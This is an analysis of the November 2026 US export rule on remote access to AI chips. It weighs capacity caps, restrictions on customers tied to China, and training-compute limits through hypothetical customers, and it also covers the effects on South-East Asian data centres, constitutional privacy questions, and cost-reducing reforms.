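| Loss of access because of headquarters or ownership | Companies in covered countries and their foreign subsidiaries | The wording of the rule; statements by Chinese companies |

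Paperwork is hardest on small customers, because checking a company takes about as much work whether it rents 64 chips or 2,000. At $5 per chip-hour, renting 64 H100s for a month costs about $230,000, and renting 2,000 costs $7.2 million. If a check cost $5,000, it would add about 2% to the smaller bill and less than 0.1% to the larger one.

The November 2026 rule also affects customers with no link to China, because an operator has to find out who owns a customer before it can rule out a link. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the details they need about ownership and use. A Swedish drug company could reasonably object to an American chip supplier keeping records of the drug company's ownership and plans.

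The limits could raise prices by making operators use their machines less efficiently. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. Each pool would then need its own spare machines for busy periods, which would add to operators' costs.

Companies outside China also lose access. Katten's list of covered countries includes Cambodia, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. Cambodian companies face the same restriction as Alibaba, although few of them are likely to need 12 million TPP.

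The affected companies could provide better evidence. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked sites together. Operators could also submit figures on waiting times and lost customers. But BIS lets them mark business information as confidential, so the most useful figures may never become public.

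### Three customers under three limits

Suppose three customers want to rent H100s from a Malaysian-owned data centre. A Malaysian university needs 64 for a month to train a model. A Malaysian company needs 2,000 to serve an existing model to its users. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent needs 1,000 for 90 days of medical research.

The assumed terms of the three limits are:

- **Capacity cap:** every customer needs approval to use more than 12 million TPP at once.
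- **Region restriction:** the terms of the November 2026 rule apply.
- **Training limit:** every customer needs approval for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference doesn't count.

| Customer | Capacity cap | Region restriction | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, 64 H100s (1.0 million TPP) | No effect | Delayed only if the operator has to import chips | No effect |
| Company serving a model, 2,000 H100s (31.7 million TPP) | Held to 757 chips until approved | Delayed only if the operator has to import chips | No effect if the provider recognises inference |
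| Medical firm with a Chinese parent, 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) | Held to 757 chips until approved | Operator needs a licence, even for chips it already has | Needs approval only for a single run of more than 29 days |

The cap most harms the company that trains no models. With 757 chips, it can serve only 38% of its users, while the medical firm can finish its 90-day project in 119 days.

The training limit affects the fewest customers as long as the provider can tell inference from training. If the provider only adds up computation and assumes 100% utilisation, the company serving a model appears to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. The university can't reach the limit in a month even at full utilisation, so no one has to examine its work.

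The region restriction's effect on the medical firm depends on who owns the firm. It could probably rent 757 chips without a licence if the data centre had no other covered customers, unless BIS applies its 50% test to individual machines as well as to the whole data centre. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes the test as applying to the main user of the item shipped, and notes that this may call into question renting bare-metal servers to Chinese customers. On that reading, the firm could need a licence for a single server if it were the only user.

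The licence requirements under BIS's 12 million TPP threshold are hard to justify by risk alone. A Chinese retailer that uses chips only to recommend products doesn't need a licence under this threshold, however many chips it uses, but a medical firm that uses 1,000 chips does.

### Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom.

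Most of the analysts in The Straits Times expected Malaysia to lose the most, because it had gained the most from the boom. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in more than 70 data centres, and its government said it was asking affected companies about the likely impact. The newspaper gives only a forecast for Thailand, by Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International. She expected investors there and in Malaysia to spend less on AI into 2027 while they waited to see how licensing would work. She also expected ordinary business computing and government AI projects to sustain wider investment in data centres.

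These forecasts date from the days around the rule's publication, and none shows that a particular project stopped. They also combine two effects. Operators may lose Chinese customers, which is the purpose of the rule, and they may wait longer for chips they want to rent to local customers. That delay would affect people the rule isn't aimed at.

Natixis's estimates imply that between 37% and 68% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has no link to China, which gives a rough idea of how many local customers the limits might affect. An operator without an American parent needs a licence to import advanced chips for those customers too.

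American companies are exempt from this requirement. Suppose a Malaysian operator and an American one each order 5,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks. The American operator can install its chips as soon as they arrive, while the Malaysian one has to wait for a licence. At $5 per chip-hour, the Malaysian operator loses up to $18 million in rental income for each month it waits, and the banks may sign contracts with its competitor.

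The exemption has a security rationale, since the US government can give orders to an American parent company. But it also gives American-owned operators an advantage over local ones even when neither has Chinese customers. Over several years, local operators could lose business or sell to American companies, leaving local customers with fewer providers. The size of the advantage depends mainly on how quickly BIS decides applications.

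The exempt companies' chip purchases still come with reporting requirements, but law firms disagree about who must meet them. Katten says the American recipients must report each month, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The exempt companies' advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has recently talked about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, but that it is unclear what policy might follow.

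BIS says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. A university in Malaysia could then lose access because its government failed to police another organisation's data centre.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Some proposed rules would require providers to know more about a customer's work than they do now. The January 2024 proposal would have made American providers report foreign customers' training runs if the resulting model could help with cyberattacks. It did not explain how a provider would know this. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines whether the US Constitution allows such duties.

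The largest cloud providers have deliberately limited their own access to customers' data. Customers can encrypt their data and keep the keys. They can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware processes data in an isolated environment that the provider's staff can't read. A duty to inspect models could force providers to build a way around these protections.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud provider is a private company, so the protection applies only if a court decides that the provider is acting as the government's agent. Lu compares this with scanning for images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because the law required American online companies to report any such images they found but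 not to search for them.

Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would have been safe for the same reason, since it covered only training runs the provider knew about. A law that made providers search customers' data for dangerous models would be much more vulnerable, because providers have no apparent business reason for such searches.

Appeals courts have split two to two on whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. The same dispute could arise if a cloud provider's automatic classifier flagged a training run and officials then wanted to see the customer's data.

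A customer would also have to show that it could reasonably expect privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data is like locking a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that it is closer to translating a text, which historically did not give the text constitutional protection. The Supreme Court has since protected mobile phone contents and location records, which favours Lu's view. The question of encrypted data in the cloud remains open.

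Lu expects courts to find that cloud customers have no constitutional right to privacy in billing records of how much computing power they bought and used. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that telephone customers had no such right in the numbers they dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business.

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech, but courts usually let the government require them to disclose factual, uncontroversial commercial information if the burden is reasonable. A requirement to report that a customer used 16,000 chips for 60 days would probably meet this test. Courts could be stricter about a requirement to report that a customer's model might help hackers, because the provider would have to make a judgement.

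Lu argues that a law forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because code can express ideas and the providers have publicly promised privacy. This is the least certain part of the argument, because courts distinguish code that expresses something from code that merely performs a function, and other scholars think some encryption software merely performs a function. The best-known case on the issue ended without a ruling in 2016, when the FBI got into a locked iPhone without Apple's help.

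People who support limits reply that providers can enforce them with billing and machine records alone. Lu largely agrees that this would avoid the constitutional problems, but warns that oversight becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. The reply is convincing for a capacity cap, because the provider needs to know only the number and type of chips. Ownership records are enough for a headquarters test. But a provider can't tell from either kind of record whether a customer is doing medical research.

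Detailed readings from inside the chips don't contain the customer's files, but they reveal more than a bill does. Researchers have used them to identify which neural-network design a job was training. A customer could argue that they reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. That decision depended heavily on the special protection of the home, so it gives a data centre's customers only limited support.

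The constitutional arguments mostly help customers in the United States. In 1990, the Supreme Court refused to apply the Fourth Amendment to a search by American agents of a foreigner's home in Mexico. The foreign customers most affected by the November 2026 rule would have to rely mainly on their own countries' privacy laws.

### Do limits drive customers to other suppliers?

Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that data centres in South-East Asia increasingly rented to Chinese customers after the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. This shows that customers look for alternatives when their access is limited, but these customers were still using American chips. Nvidia kept much of the business, while the US government lost some control over who used the chips.

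Limits on renting chips leave companies with fewer alternatives. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new rule left all Chinese companies with less advanced computing power and would probably delay Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. These warnings suggest that neither company could easily rent equivalent chips elsewhere.

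Lau expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. Analysts and industry leaders in China predicted something similar, but some of them have an interest in persuading Washington that its controls will backfire. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% in the July-to-September quarter, to about $7.6 billion, and its chief executive presented a new AI chip in September. Both happened before the rule, so they don't establish that the rule will push Chinese companies toward domestic chips.

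A later rise in sales of Chinese chips wouldn't prove that the rental limit caused it, because Chinese companies are losing chips they could buy as well as chips they could rent. CNA also reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, although the US government had approved some sales to China.

The Straits Times doubts that the largest American cloud providers will take on Chinese customers who lose access elsewhere, even though the rule doesn't forbid it within the United States. So a large, immediate move to other suppliers seems unlikely. A gradual move to Chinese-made chips is much more plausible, and would permanently reduce the number of customers the United States can influence.

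Customers without a Chinese parent company have an easier choice. If the Malaysian university's local provider is still waiting for chips, the university can rent from an American-owned data centre nearby. A cap that only one provider imposes does little except send honest customers to its competitors. The company with 2,000 chips, for example, could divide its service among three providers with little loss of speed, though it would have to manage three contracts.

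### Ways to lower the costs

High thresholds help the most customers for the least effort. The university uses about a twelfth of the 12 million TPP threshold, so a provider can approve it automatically without asking about its research. But the threshold needs regular revision as chips improve. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100. After another increase of that size, 64 chips would bring the university almost to the threshold, above which it would face checks meant for much larger customers.

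The licence requirement for five countries applies to purchases of any size, even eight H100s for a hospital in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule had an allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year for small buyers, but Holland & Knight lists it among the provisions that the new rule removes. Smugglers can buy chips through several small companies, which gave BIS a reason to be careful. A much lower allowance, such as 2 million TPP (126 H100s), would cover the hospital while making each front company far less useful to smugglers.

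This allowance would not help a university that rents computing power, because the licence applies to its provider's order, which may be for thousands of chips. Approving the provider in advance would help the university more. The new rule also removes the Diffusion Rule's system for approving operators, but the exception that Holland & Knight describes for approved companies in the United Arab Emirates suggests that BIS still considers the idea workable.

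Deadlines for licensing decisions matter most to customers with short projects. A licence that takes six weeks is useless to a university that has funding and staff for only one particular month. But a deadline does little unless the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would protect customers, though it would also let a dangerous project proceed if the regulator lacked the staff to review it in time.

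BIS could let an operator that applied on time continue an existing service until BIS decides. An automatic extension is reasonable for a small customer like the medical firm but dangerous for a developer with 16,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, the medical firm's 1,000 chips would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in an extra month, while the developer's would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵, more than the EU's threshold.

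Appeals can correct a wrong refusal, but they rarely restore the lost time. They help the company with 2,000 chips, which needs the chips for years and can afford lawyers, more than a university with a one-month project. US law leaves little room to challenge BIS in court, so Congress or BIS would have to create a useful appeal process. An independent reviewer could at least check simple facts quickly, such as whether the medical firm's parent is Chinese.

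Exemptions for named uses can prevent the most obvious harm, but someone has to verify the use. Inspecting a medical project could reveal patients' data and unpublished research. Medicine is also a broad category, and a model that helps design proteins for drugs might help design toxins.

A limit on size would make such an exemption safer. If the medical firm lied and trained a language model on all 1,000 chips, it could perform only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than a third of the EU's threshold. BIS could reasonably accept declarations for projects of this size and check a few at random.
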